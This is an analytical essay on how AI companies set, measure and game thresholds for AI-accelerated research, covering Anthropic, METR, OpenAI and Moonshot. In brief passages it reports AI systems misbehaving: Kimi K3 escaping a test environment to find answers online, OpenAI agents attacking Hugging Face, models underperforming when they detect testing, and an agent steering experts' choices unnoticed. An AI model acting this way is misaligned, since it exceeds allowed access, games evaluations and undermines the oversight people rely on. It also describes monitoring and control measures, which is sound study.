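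Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling progress takes much more labor than this. Algorithmic progress has to become about two to three times faster, as in the policy's own example. But researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and AI tools do not supply more chips. If labor and computing power for experiments matter about equally, labor has to speed up by the square of that factor, or about four to nine times.

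Cotra adds that faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI's help has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. She roughly estimates that Anthropic would now need a labor acceleration of about ten, and notes that its staff informally report about twelve.

The two approaches give very different results for that figure. With a labor acceleration of 12, Greenblatt's formula gives overall progress 4.3 times as fast. If it used Cotra's square root instead of counting three quarters of the extra speed, algorithmic progress would be about 3.5 times as fast and overall progress about twice as fast (2/5 × 3.5 + 3/5 = 2). That is close to what METR later measured, but the staff's estimate is too rough to show which approach is right. Anyone who ties a threshold to productivity would have to choose between them in advance.

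The amount of code that researchers produce is an even less direct measure. Participants in a LessWrong discussion of an analysis by METR's Thomas Kwa considered how other work limits the benefit of faster coding. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and nothing else speeds up, even instant coding could at most double the amount of finished research. Kwa's analysis is his personal view, and others at METR disagree with it.

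### An estimate of 1.97

An effect threshold can avoid these conversions by measuring progress directly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered its models as of July 15. In the public version, the company said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less confident than before that it was still below the threshold, SiliconANGLE reported.

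The private version was less reassuring. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the factor was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered a true factor above two plausible. METR, which saw the private version, calculated that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

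The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure. In the policy's example, it is the difference between a 76-fold and an 81-fold gain in a year. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". This seems right, because a reader of the public report could easily have assumed that the figure was well below two.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low. But METR thought the company had plausibly already crossed the threshold, which METR describes as an early warning. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking it had not. A company can cross an early-warning threshold while the danger is still low, so a finding of low risk does not show that the company is below the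 threshold.

### METR's measurement

METR published that review on November 5 together with a broader study of the company, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the study in detail.

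METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but did not mention that the estimate covered only well-specified tasks. METR is uncertain how progress on these tasks relates to wider abilities.

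The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In the policy's example, rates 1.5 and 2.8 times as fast would correspond to yearly gains of 27-fold and about 470-fold.

The estimate also depends on how METR analyzes the data, with other reasonable choices giving factors from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4. METR says the gap may exist because the index understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Many of the benchmarks are also close to saturation, and Kinniment and colleagues warned later in November that abilities relevant to AI research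 are becoming harder to measure.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Someone who looked only at public models could still argue that Mythos was a single jump rather than a lasting change of pace. An outside body applying an effect threshold would therefore need access to models before their release.

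#### Was the threshold already crossed?

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, though factors other than AI had probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. These findings fit the policy's conditions on automation and on whether the trend is likely to continue.

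Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the study, read it as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The central figures do not quite support this on a strict reading of the policy, which requires the pace of progress to be twice what it was in the past and twice what it would have been without AI. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been about 1.18. The pace with AI would then be about 1.6 times as fast (1.9 ÷ 1.18).

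Both factors could still be above two, given METR's uncertainty. Whether the threshold has been crossed also depends on which earlier period Anthropic uses as its baseline. In August the company was fairly confident that the acceleration in 2025 came mainly from causes other than AI. If that faster pace lasted for three generations of models, it could become the baseline, and Anthropic would have to double it to cross the threshold. The policy's February wording avoided this problem by setting the baseline as 2018 to 2024, although nobody had measured progress in those years very precisely either.

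Readers can't fully check METR's conclusion and have to rely on its judgment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks. Anthropic said this information could help other developers accelerate. That concern is legitimate, since publishing the evidence might increase the danger that the threshold is meant to address.

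There are some grounds for doing so. METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it used free access to Anthropic's models. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticizing redactions might affect its future access to companies.

### Met by expectation

Anthropic's own position changed quickly that autumn, as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Zinner compares three versions of the prospectus. On October 26, the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2, it added that this had already occurred and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On November 10, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ...".

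The day before, Anthropic had published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it judged that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the system card concerns one model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research.

The word "expect" in the policy made the November determination possible. Without it, Anthropic would have had to wait for the results of faster research to appear in its models. If the pace of progress doubled on January 1, the company's models would be only three months ahead of the old trend by the end of March. If individual models often fell up to four months above or below the trend, nobody could distinguish the acceleration from an unusually good model until May at the earliest, four months after the research sped up.

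An expectation is harder for outsiders to check than a measurement. Anthropic's filing did not specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Its redactions also kept METR from describing some material, including forecasts for future models. Because Anthropic reported that it had crossed the threshold, this lack of evidence is much less concerning than if it had relied on private forecasts to report that it had not.

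The determination also exposed a problem with the policy's wording. The policy requires outside review of a heavily redacted risk report if the report covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses the automated research threshold. But Anthropic met the threshold through its rate of progress, without finding that any particular model had crossed it, so it's unclear which model, if any, triggers the review. An effect threshold would work better if its duties applied to the company from the date of the determination.

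### What each anchor would have announced

The different versions of the threshold would have given warnings many months apart, and some would have given none.

| Measure | Result | When |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take an expert two to eight hours | Probably crossed | Between late 2025 and February 2026 |
| Doubled productivity, as some read the February policy | Crossed, by the median staff estimate | February 2026 |
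| Replacing an entry-level researcher | Disputed among staff | From April 2026 |
| Doubled progress, as observed | Too close to call | Plausibly by July 15, 2026 |
| Doubled progress, as expected | Crossed | November 10, 2026 |
| Replacing the entire research staff | Not close, according to Anthropic | Not by November 2026 |

The dates for the expert tasks are inferred from METR's time horizons, which were about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and twelve for Claude Opus 4.6. The dates assume that a model passes if it succeeds half the time. Anthropic's own tests differed and might have given another date. The expert-task measure would have given the earliest warning, but a model that can do a morning of expert work does not necessarily speed up a whole company.

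Measuring automation levels would have shown a rapid change in mid-2026, with the share of research that Claude "leads" reaching 26% in August. But Anthropic had not set a threshold at any share, so the change would not have crossed one.

The acceleration would not have crossed the threshold for replacing the whole staff. METR found that AI working without people could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". Yet the pace of progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI.

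The entry-level threshold would have been more useful as a warning, because the answers from Anthropic's staff began to change in April, seven months before the November filing. But Anthropic had removed that threshold from its policy in February, after finding it increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed it. When OpenAI announced in September that it had an automated research intern, Anthropic no longer had a threshold at that level of seniority.

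## How thresholds are gamed and how they drift

A critic could say that Anthropic dropped its entry-level researcher threshold to avoid being held to it. The company said that ruling out that a model had reached the threshold had come to depend on subjective assessments, which would be a sensible reason to replace any threshold. An outsider who saw only the old and new policies could not tell which account was right.

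A threshold can change through gaming, drift or correction. Gaming means altering the wording, the test or the system to get a different result while the danger stays the same. Drift happens when a threshold's meaning changes without anyone intending it, for instance because the job it names has changed. Correction means fixing a mistake or replacing a poor measure with a better one.

| Question | Gaming | Drift | Honest correction |
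|---|---|---|---|
| Did the developer announce the change before it knew the result? | Usually not | Nobody announces it, because nobody decided on it | Yes, or it publishes the result under both the old rule and the new one |
| Does the change loosen the rule? | Yes, if the developer wants to stay below the threshold | It can go either way | It can go either way |
| Can an outsider check the reason? | No, or the reason fails the check | Nobody gives a reason, but outsiders can compare past and present conditions | Yes |

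The answers to these questions can't prove a motive. METR corrected its time horizons in March 2026, long after it knew the results, but outsiders can rerun its analysis. Anthropic's change does badly on the first two questions because it came after the difficulty arose and made the threshold harder to reach. It does better on the third because METR's later criticism of the staff survey supports the claim that the evidence had become subjective.

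Reporting against both the old and new versions of a threshold for a while would remove much of the doubt. Anthropic kept asking staff in April whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher, even though the answers no longer had consequences under its policy. However, double reporting takes time, and old tests eventually saturate.

Outsiders struggle to tell whether a developer revised a threshold before or after learning the result, because companies test models internally long before release. A developer could revise a threshold in March and publish a result in May that it had known since February. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), a comparison of developers' reports on chemical and biological tests, recommends that developers publicly register in advance an indicative set of results that would signal a substantial rise in risk. This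 would help, but people could still argue over whether a result meets an indicative standard, and outsiders would still need to know when testing began.

### Changes that readers don't hear about

People can ask these questions only about changes they have noticed. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of seven developers' safety frameworks. Developers had published some account of their changes for eight of the revisions, and Zhu checked whether those accounts covered each of the 392 changes that affected what a commitment required.

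The accounts disclosed only 36% of these changes along with their direction. For another 34%, they mentioned the kind of commitment but not how it had changed. They left out the remaining 30%. Zhu counts both of the last two groups as "silent", which gives the headline figure of 64%.

Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Including the new commitments that the revisions added lowers the share to a little under half. The developers' accounts of the revisions did not identify 70% of the weakened commitments, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones.

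This pattern could arise without any plan to hide things. People who write a changelog may overlook changes they didn't mean to make, though such oversight should affect changes in both directions about equally. Zhu thinks the imbalance fits better with organizations presenting themselves favorably to outsiders, but draws no conclusion about intent, since the writers may just be enthusiastic about their new measures. The exact figures are also uncertain, because Claude models did the first round of coding and all the reliability checks, and they often disagreed with Zhu about whether an account had described a change fully or only partly.

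One of the changes made an effect threshold less precise. Google DeepMind's framework once referred to AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The next version dropped the "2x" and replaced the dates with "historical rates", while the announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened". An assessor could now count a 1.5x speed-up as substantial, or decide that a 2.5x speed-up is not. Whatever the company's reason for the change, it now has more freedom to decide whether the threshold has been met.

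The best check is a redline, a copy of the new text with every alteration marked. Anthropic has published one for five of its seven revisions, but not for its largest, the rewrite of February 2026. Neither California nor the European Union requires redlines. California's law requires a justification within 30 days of a material change, and the European code of practice calls for a changelog of how and why the framework changed. Zhu recommends also requiring developers to list each material change and its direction. A list would save readers from searching through hundreds of marked edits, but neither a list nor a redline can reveal drift, which happens when changes in the world alter what a threshold means without any change to its text.

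### Redefining the job

Thresholds based on human jobs are the easiest to redefine. OpenAI set a goal of building an automated "research intern", defined the term itself and then announced that it had met the goal. A loose definition of a job helps a company that wants to impress investors, but a strict one helps it avoid crossing a safety threshold, because each added duty is something AI may not be able to do yet. For example, the company could argue that a real research engineer also trains new colleagues.

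To prevent this, the developer can write down the job's duties before testing begins and ask people who hire for the same job elsewhere to judge the work. These judges have no stake in the answer, but they don't know the developer's code or tools, and the developer still chooses which work they see unless an auditor draws the sample.

A job can also shift toward tasks AI can't do without anyone redefining it. Suppose that in 2024 a research engineer spends 24 hours of a 40-hour week writing code and 16 hours choosing and checking experiments. AI then learns to write all the code, which is 60% of the job. Engineers hand over most of the coding, and by 2026 they spend 4 hours a week on code and 36 on experiments. If AI then learns to do half of the experimental work, it can do 80% of the 2024 job (24 + 8 of 40 hours) but only 55% of the 2026 job (4 + 18 of 40 hours). An assessor who always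 used the current job would record a fall from 60% to 55%, even though the AI had become more capable.

A dated job description prevents drift only if somebody can still test models against it. The developer could keep an archive of real assignments from the chosen year, along with the finished work, and give the assignments to new models. Some of the archive may leak into training data, which would make the models look more capable than they are. The archive will also lack duties that appeared later, such as supervising hundreds of agents, and one of those may matter most for safety.

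When a threshold includes a cost condition, a developer can also delay declaring it crossed by choosing which prices to use. If a team costs $5 million a year, AI might do the same work for $4 million at what the developer pays for computing, or $12 million at the prices it charges customers. Only the first figure would meet Google DeepMind's condition of comparable costs. The framework should therefore state which prices to use and whether to include the cost of human review. An auditor would have to confirm the figures, because companies rarely publish what they pay for computing.

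### Choosing the test

Companies have a commercial reason to publish their best test results. Chatbot Arena is a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied data from the site covering 2 million comparisons and 243 models from 42 developers. It found that the site let a few developers test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4 in 2025.

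Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even if every test is fair. If 27 versions are equally good and each score has a typical random error of 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 20 points too high. In practice some versions are better than others, so part of the gain is real, but the published score doesn't show how much.

Developers can also train for a particular test. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Some of this gain may be real progress at giving users answers they like, though the researchers attribute it to overfitting, meaning the model learned the test's peculiarities. They disclose that most of them worked at Cohere, a developer that competes on Arena.

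*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes other cases. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said in an interview that Llama 4's results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test built by Epoch AI, and the two organizations kept the funding quiet until OpenAI released its o3 model. OpenAI had agreed not to train on the test, but only verbally. Outsiders had no way to check whether it kept to the agreement, though none of this shows that it trained on the test.

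Evidence for a wider problem is weaker. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares nine benchmarks on which leading developers had publicly reported scores with ten on which they had not. If developers were tuning their models for the first group or reporting selectively, the two groups should have given noticeably different estimates of the models' abilities. The paper found no statistically significant difference, but with only 19 benchmarks, it could easily have missed a modest effect.

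The incentive is the opposite for a safety threshold, since a developer that wants to avoid new obligations needs a low score. The lowest-scoring of 27 equally good versions would look about 20 points weaker than it is. The same company may therefore want a high score for its launch announcement and a low one for its safety report. Outsiders can check for this by comparing the two documents. If the model had search tools and many attempts in the tests for the announcement but neither in those for the safety report, the developer should have to explain the difference or repeat the safety test.

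Weak elicitation is probably the easiest way to get a low score, whether by design or through haste. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) notes that adjusting the software around a model often changes its score more than moving to the next generation of models does. A claim that a model can't do something therefore means little unless the developer also states how much computing and effort went into the attempt. Testing at several budgets is better still. If a model solves 20% of the tasks at $5 each, 35% at $50 and 50% at $500, the test hasn't reached the model's limit. If it solves 20% at all three, the low score is much more convincing. Models may also underperform when they recognize that they are being tested, so even a flat result needs support from other evidence.

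Singh and colleagues propose forbidding developers to withdraw scores from the Arena after submitting a model. A similar rule for safety tests would require developers to disclose every run. Outsiders can't see runs that a company doesn't disclose, so enforcing the rule would depend on auditors with access to the company's records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that public reporting of outside audits is inconsistent, and that developers' reports often mention outside evaluators only in general terms, with few details of their methods.

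### A deliberately weaker model

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot deliberately lowered the hacking score of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data so that the release would not push the limits of what freely available models can do. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material included.

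Both scores are for versions of the new model. The previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%, so Moonshot's public models still got better at hacking. Moonshot's cuts removed about a sixth of the improvement (9.5 of 57.2 points) and left the new model with more than twice K3's success rate.

Moonshot was open about what it had done, which counts strongly against calling this gaming. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls the account frank but notes that it appeared in a launch post rather than a technical report, and that nobody outside could check the figures before the weights came out. Outsiders can use the weights to test the released version but not the unreleased one, so they have to take the size of the reduction on trust. Scores for this family of models also deserve a close look because in August Kimi K3 escaped from a test's closed environment and found the answers online.

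A lower score means the model is safer only if it has lost an ability that attackers need. Removing training material that resembles the test could lower the score and leave the ability almost intact, so evaluators should look for a similar drop on tests that the developer didn't use. The loss also has to last, but anyone who has the weights can train the model further, so evaluators should find out how much effort it would take to restore the ability. If a small team could do it in a day, removing the material would offer little protection.

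How much the cuts help also depends on how many exploits the attack needs. Assuming that attempts are independent, an attacker who needs one working exploit and has two flaws to try would succeed 96% of the time with the released version and 99% with the uncut one. If the attack needs ten exploits to work in a row, it would succeed 12% of the time with the released version and 37% with the uncut one.

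Attackers can also choose another model. By Moonshot's count, V4.1-Flash, a rival open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, solved 85.7%. The cuts thus moved Kimi K3.1 Pro from above V4.1-Flash to below it, which fits Moonshot's aim of not extending what open models can do. But this kind of standard drifts, because each time a rival releases a stronger model, the next release can be more dangerous and still meet it. Such releases are also permanent, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports the UK AI Security Institute's warning that the growing hacking skills of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

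Moonshot's cuts seem to be a real but modest precaution. A threshold of 85% on its test would have put one version above the line and the other below it, but nobody has shown that a model scoring 81% is safe to release. Both versions would have exceeded a threshold of 50%.

### Approval in name only

A system can stay below an autonomy threshold as long as a person formally approves its actions. Carmakers have already used this kind of argument. California requires a permit to test vehicles with Level 3 automation or above on public roads, even with a safety driver on board, and permit holders must report collisions and how often drivers take over.

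In December 2016 Uber put self-driving cars on the streets of San Francisco without a permit, arguing that the rules didn't apply because a person had to watch the cars constantly. The state revoked the registrations of 16 cars within days, and Uber later applied for a permit. Tesla had more success with a similar argument. In late 2020 it told California's Department of Motor Vehicles that its software for city streets was a Level 2 system, because the driver had to stay attentive and ready to act. Its customers could therefore test unfinished versions on public roads without a testing permit or the reports it requires. In January 2022 the department said it was reconsidering whether the software was exempt.

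Both companies accurately described what they expected of the person in the driver's seat. The dispute was over whether the level should depend on that person's role or on the kind of system being developed. SAE levels depend on the intended design, so a Level 4 prototype is still Level 4 while a test driver supervises it. But outsiders can't easily check what a manufacturer intends, and Tesla told regulators that it expected the finished feature to stay at Level 2 while promising the public cars that would drive themselves.

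US federal regulators partly got around the problem in 2021 by ordering companies to report serious crashes involving Level 2 systems as well as more automated ones. A company could no longer avoid reporting by choosing a lower level. An equivalent rule for AI would require reports of serious incidents regardless of how many people approve an agent's actions. Its weakness is that reports come only after something has gone wrong.

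#### How much an approver decides

Even a conscientious approver may have little influence on the result. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested that assumption in a randomized trial for the company. Fifty practitioners analyzed data with an AI coding agent and then made a policy recommendation. They faced four choices of method, each with two defensible options. Without the participants' knowledge, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favor, and the agent then made the best honest case for it.

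In 86% of decisions, participants chose the option their agent had been assigned to favor. An agent with no influence would have matched their choices about half the time, so the result is consistent with the agent determining 72% of the decisions and having no effect on the rest (0.72 + 0.28 × 0.5 = 0.86). More than half of the participants still rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent.

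According to the German site KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the task was to assess an advice program for farms run by a fictional cooperative, and it took about an hour. In 39% of the decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. When they had already taken a position and the agent disagreed, they switched to its position 60% of the time.

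Both options in the study were always reasonable, so it doesn't show that experts would approve something harmful or plainly wrong. The agent's effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 percentage points, and not statistically significant (*p* = 0.069). In an exploratory analysis, though, the four coin flips correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started, which makes the registration a weaker safeguard, but this probably matters little because the main effect is so large.

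Ordinary agents have preferences even when they aren't randomly assigned a side. According to KIberblick, an agent without an assigned side chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If thousands of people work with the same agent, it could push most of them toward the same choices, and their signatures would look like thousands of independent judgments.

AI companies also have a strong reason to make approval quick. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that Claude's sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. They also report that the company's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, of which people review about 50, or one in 2,000. Although these reviews happen after the agents have acted, whereas approval comes before, they show how little of the flagged work a company may be able to have people check.

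A developer can test whether its approvers make a difference by measuring how long they take, inserting requests with known faults to see how many they catch, and having them record their own choice before they see the agent's. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose that companies also track how researchers spend their time, what AI systems have permission to do, and which errors human review has missed.

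These checks also have limits. A low rejection rate may mean that approvers are careless or that the agent makes few mistakes. Planted faults cover only the kinds of mistake someone thought of, and approvers who expect them may be more careful than usual. Small samples also leave a lot of doubt. If an approver catches eight of ten planted faults, their true detection rate could be from about 44% to 97%.

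### Arguing about the cause

With an effect threshold, a developer can dispute what caused the effect. Suppose a company crosses the threshold when AI makes its progress at least twice as fast as it would have been without AI, and its pace rises from 1 to 2.2. If AI caused the whole increase, the company has crossed the threshold. If other causes account for a tenth of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.12, and AI has made progress only 1.96 times as fast (2.2 ÷ 1.12). The company could therefore stay below the threshold by attributing, perhaps correctly, a small part of the gain to better chips or a good year of hiring.

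Choosing how to divide up the credit before the results are in would prevent anyone from picking the method that gives the most convenient answer. The framework could also add a simpler threshold that applies whenever progress reaches a certain pace, whatever the cause. This would produce some false alarms, for example after a large purchase of chips. But rapid progress leaves less time to test each new model, even when people are responsible for the progress.

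Chan and colleagues argue that no single measure perfectly tracks the automation of AI research or its effects, but that several measures can make up for one another's weaknesses. A company that credits its progress to people rather than to AI should be able to show more researchers or more hours of human work. That explanation is less believable if its headcount is flat while its spending on computing and its use of AI in important decisions both rise. A company can avoid this comparison by reporting only the measures it likes. Pistillo and colleagues point out that AI companies currently disclose such information voluntarily, sporadically and each by its own metrics.

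Secrecy makes these arguments harder to settle. The evidence that best explains an acceleration may also help competitors accelerate, as Anthropic's case showed. Chan and colleagues suggest sharing sensitive measures only with auditors or governments, and perhaps publishing totals for the whole industry. The most useful check on redactions is an outside reviewer who sees all the evidence and can say publicly whether the hidden parts make it look more or less likely that a threshold was crossed, as METR did at Anthropic. A legal right of access would make it easier for a reviewer to contradict the company, though readers would still have to trust the reviewer's judgment.

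## Tying a threshold to a safety commitment

An outside reviewer's finding that a company has crossed a threshold protects people only if the company has committed to act on it. The threshold needs to be clearly linked to the harm the commitment is meant to prevent, give warning while there is still time to act, and be something that outsiders can check and the company can't easily redefine. The commitment also has to specify who must do what, by when, and what happens if they fail.

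| What a commitment needs | Role threshold | Task threshold | Autonomy threshold | Effect threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Late for whole teams, earlier for junior jobs | Early, if the tasks are steps toward the harm | Less necessary for permissions, because the developer decides when to grant them | Late, unless a forecast counts |
| A result outsiders can check | Hard, because the evidence is the company's own work | Easiest, because others can rerun the test | Possible with access to settings and logs | Hard without private data |
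| A link to the harm | Strong where scarce experts are the barrier | Needs a further argument | Strong for sabotage, weak for misuse | Strongest |
| Resistance to redefinition | Weak without a dated job description | Strong until the test saturates | Weak if a token approval counts | Depends on the baseline and on how people divide the credit |
| An action that still helps | Restrict the AI before it takes over the work | Start building safeguards | Withhold the permission | Slow down |

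The scales that give the earliest warning tend to have the weakest link to the harm. AI can pass a programming test long before it could run a research project, but the developer can truthfully reply that passing the test hurts nobody. A doubling in the pace of AI progress is much closer to what people fear, but by the time anyone has measured it, the acceleration is under way. Anthropic's wording lets the company act when it expects a doubling, which gives an earlier warning but one that is harder to check.

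Thresholds based on a job role are especially hard for outsiders to check. To judge whether AI could replace OpenAI's engineers, an outsider would have to see the engineers' assignments, their code and what the AI did with both. A commitment based on a role therefore needs a named assessor with access to those records.

A threshold based on permissions is different because the developer decides when to cross it. The developer can promise not to let agents start large training runs until certain safeguards work, however long that takes. The promise would not stop a thief who copied the model, or an agent that found a way around the controls.

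The action has to be specific enough that a company could fail to take it. Nobody can enforce a promise to "strengthen safeguards as appropriate". A better commitment might read: "If the outside tester finds that a model solves half of these tasks, we will cut its agents off from the internet within seven days, and reconnect them only when the tester confirms that the listed controls work." This wording specifies who judges, what the company must do, by when, and when it can reconnect the agents.

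### How to set a safety margin

Safeguards take time to build, so a threshold placed at the danger point itself comes too late. If an ability grows at a steady rate, the right place for the trigger is:

trigger = danger point ÷ 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time)

Suppose a measured ability doubles every 105 days, close to the recent pace of METR's time horizons, and safeguards take 180 days to build. The ability will double about 1.71 times in that time (180 ÷ 105), which makes it about 3.3 times greater (2^1.71). The trigger therefore has to be set at the danger point divided by about 3.3. If a time horizon of 160 hours would be dangerous, work on the safeguards has to start at about 49 hours.

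This assumes that the company notices at once. If it tests its models every 90 days and takes 30 more to analyze the results and decide, the lead time could be 300 days. The margin would be about 7.2, and the trigger would fall to 22 hours. If the measured horizon is also too low by a factor of 2.3, the systematic error discussed earlier for METR's figures, the trigger would fall below 10 hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had already passed that level in February 2026. A company that took this danger point seriously would have to start building safeguards long before its models looked dangerous.

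Faster progress uses up the margin sooner.

| Doubling time | Margin needed for 180 days of work | When a 3.3-fold margin runs out |
|---|---|---|
| 105 days | 3.3 | Day 180 |
| 70 days | 5.9 | Day 120 |
| 52.5 days | 10.8 | Day 90 |

If the doubling time halves, the margin needed is squared, and it's too late to move the trigger once a company's models have passed it. So the commitment needs a fallback. If the ability reaches the danger point on day 120 and the safeguards won't be ready until day 180, the company has to keep the model out of use, or stop developing it, for those 60 days. It should also recalculate the margin after every test, using the fastest recent doubling time.

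AI might also speed up the work on safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) predicts that models will soon do most security work. If the doubling time and the time needed to build safeguards both halved, the margin would stay at 3.3. But the company would be relying on AI to build defenses against AI, and outside reviews and new hardware may not speed up as much.

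The formula works for a time horizon, which can double repeatedly. It doesn't work for a success rate, which can't exceed 100%, or for a job, because a third of a research engineer has no clear meaning. To leave a margin, a role threshold has to be set at a more junior job or a smaller share of the work. Ability can also jump between models, as it did on the UK AI Security Institute's hardest network, so the margin should be at least as large as the biggest recent jump.

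It is easier to write a safety margin into a policy than to verify it. Anthropic's first policy included a sixfold buffer based on the scale of training. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish that buffer, because it could not confidently predict abilities at larger scales with its techniques. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

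### OpenAI's restrictions on Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI required all work with its model Astra to meet the company's strictest security standard, with stronger isolation from the internet and from other internal networks. It did so because of preliminary evidence that Astra had "critical" hacking ability, before it was sure that the model had crossed that threshold.

OpenAI also extended its monitoring from training and testing to every use of Astra with tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at each token and flag suspicious cases for a more thorough automated investigation. When the system raises its most serious alert, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is false. If they can't, they should pause the activity. The monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it covers. On August 18, many Astra workloads did not yet meet the new standard.

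The following week, Astra-class models used 59.2% less computing power, but increased use by other models offset about 85% of that drop. OpenAI's figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the computing power in the training workloads it analyzed, and that the total fell by only about 2%. The threshold therefore changed which models OpenAI trained much more than it changed the amount of training.

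Training a weaker model instead may be good enough for the danger in question, because the aim was to keep a model skilled at hacking out of poorly protected environments. It would be a poor result for a commitment meant to slow AI progress, because the company could use the same chips to advance its other models. OpenAI argues that discussions about the pace of AI should consider how best to use computing power affected by new controls. A commitment about pace would have to limit total computing power or reserve the freed portion for safety research.

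OpenAI acted early, but its actions only partly matched its framework. The framework requires OpenAI to halt development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards, but some Astra training continued. OpenAI may have thought that its new controls were adequate, or that preliminary evidence did not yet require a halt. A framework should state in advance what a company must do when a model *may* have crossed a threshold, since that is the situation the company is most likely to face.

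OpenAI took stronger action after an incident than it did in response to the threshold. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it paused one kind of training on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. Until then, it had not monitored all training and use involving tools. A threshold based only on the models' abilities would not have revealed that gap in monitoring.

### Anthropic's dropped commitment to pause

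Anthropic's earlier policies committed it to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable regardless of what its competitors did, which could have required a pause. The February 2026 rewrite ended that unilateral commitment. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever others do from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone.

Its main reason is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If a careful company pauses and the others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledges that this had not yet happened but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

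Whether a pause makes the world safer depends on how rivals respond. Suppose Anthropic's models add one percentage point to the yearly risk of a catastrophe and a less careful rival's add five. A pause by Anthropic would remove its one point, but the rival's risk might rise because it would no longer have Anthropic's safety research to use or its standards to match. The pause would reduce the total risk only if that rise were less than one point.

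Nobody can measure these numbers, and a company that profits from continuing is a poor judge of them. Every developer can also argue that its rivals are worse, and if they all do, nobody pauses. In November 2026, a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers cited the dropped commitment as one of their reasons.

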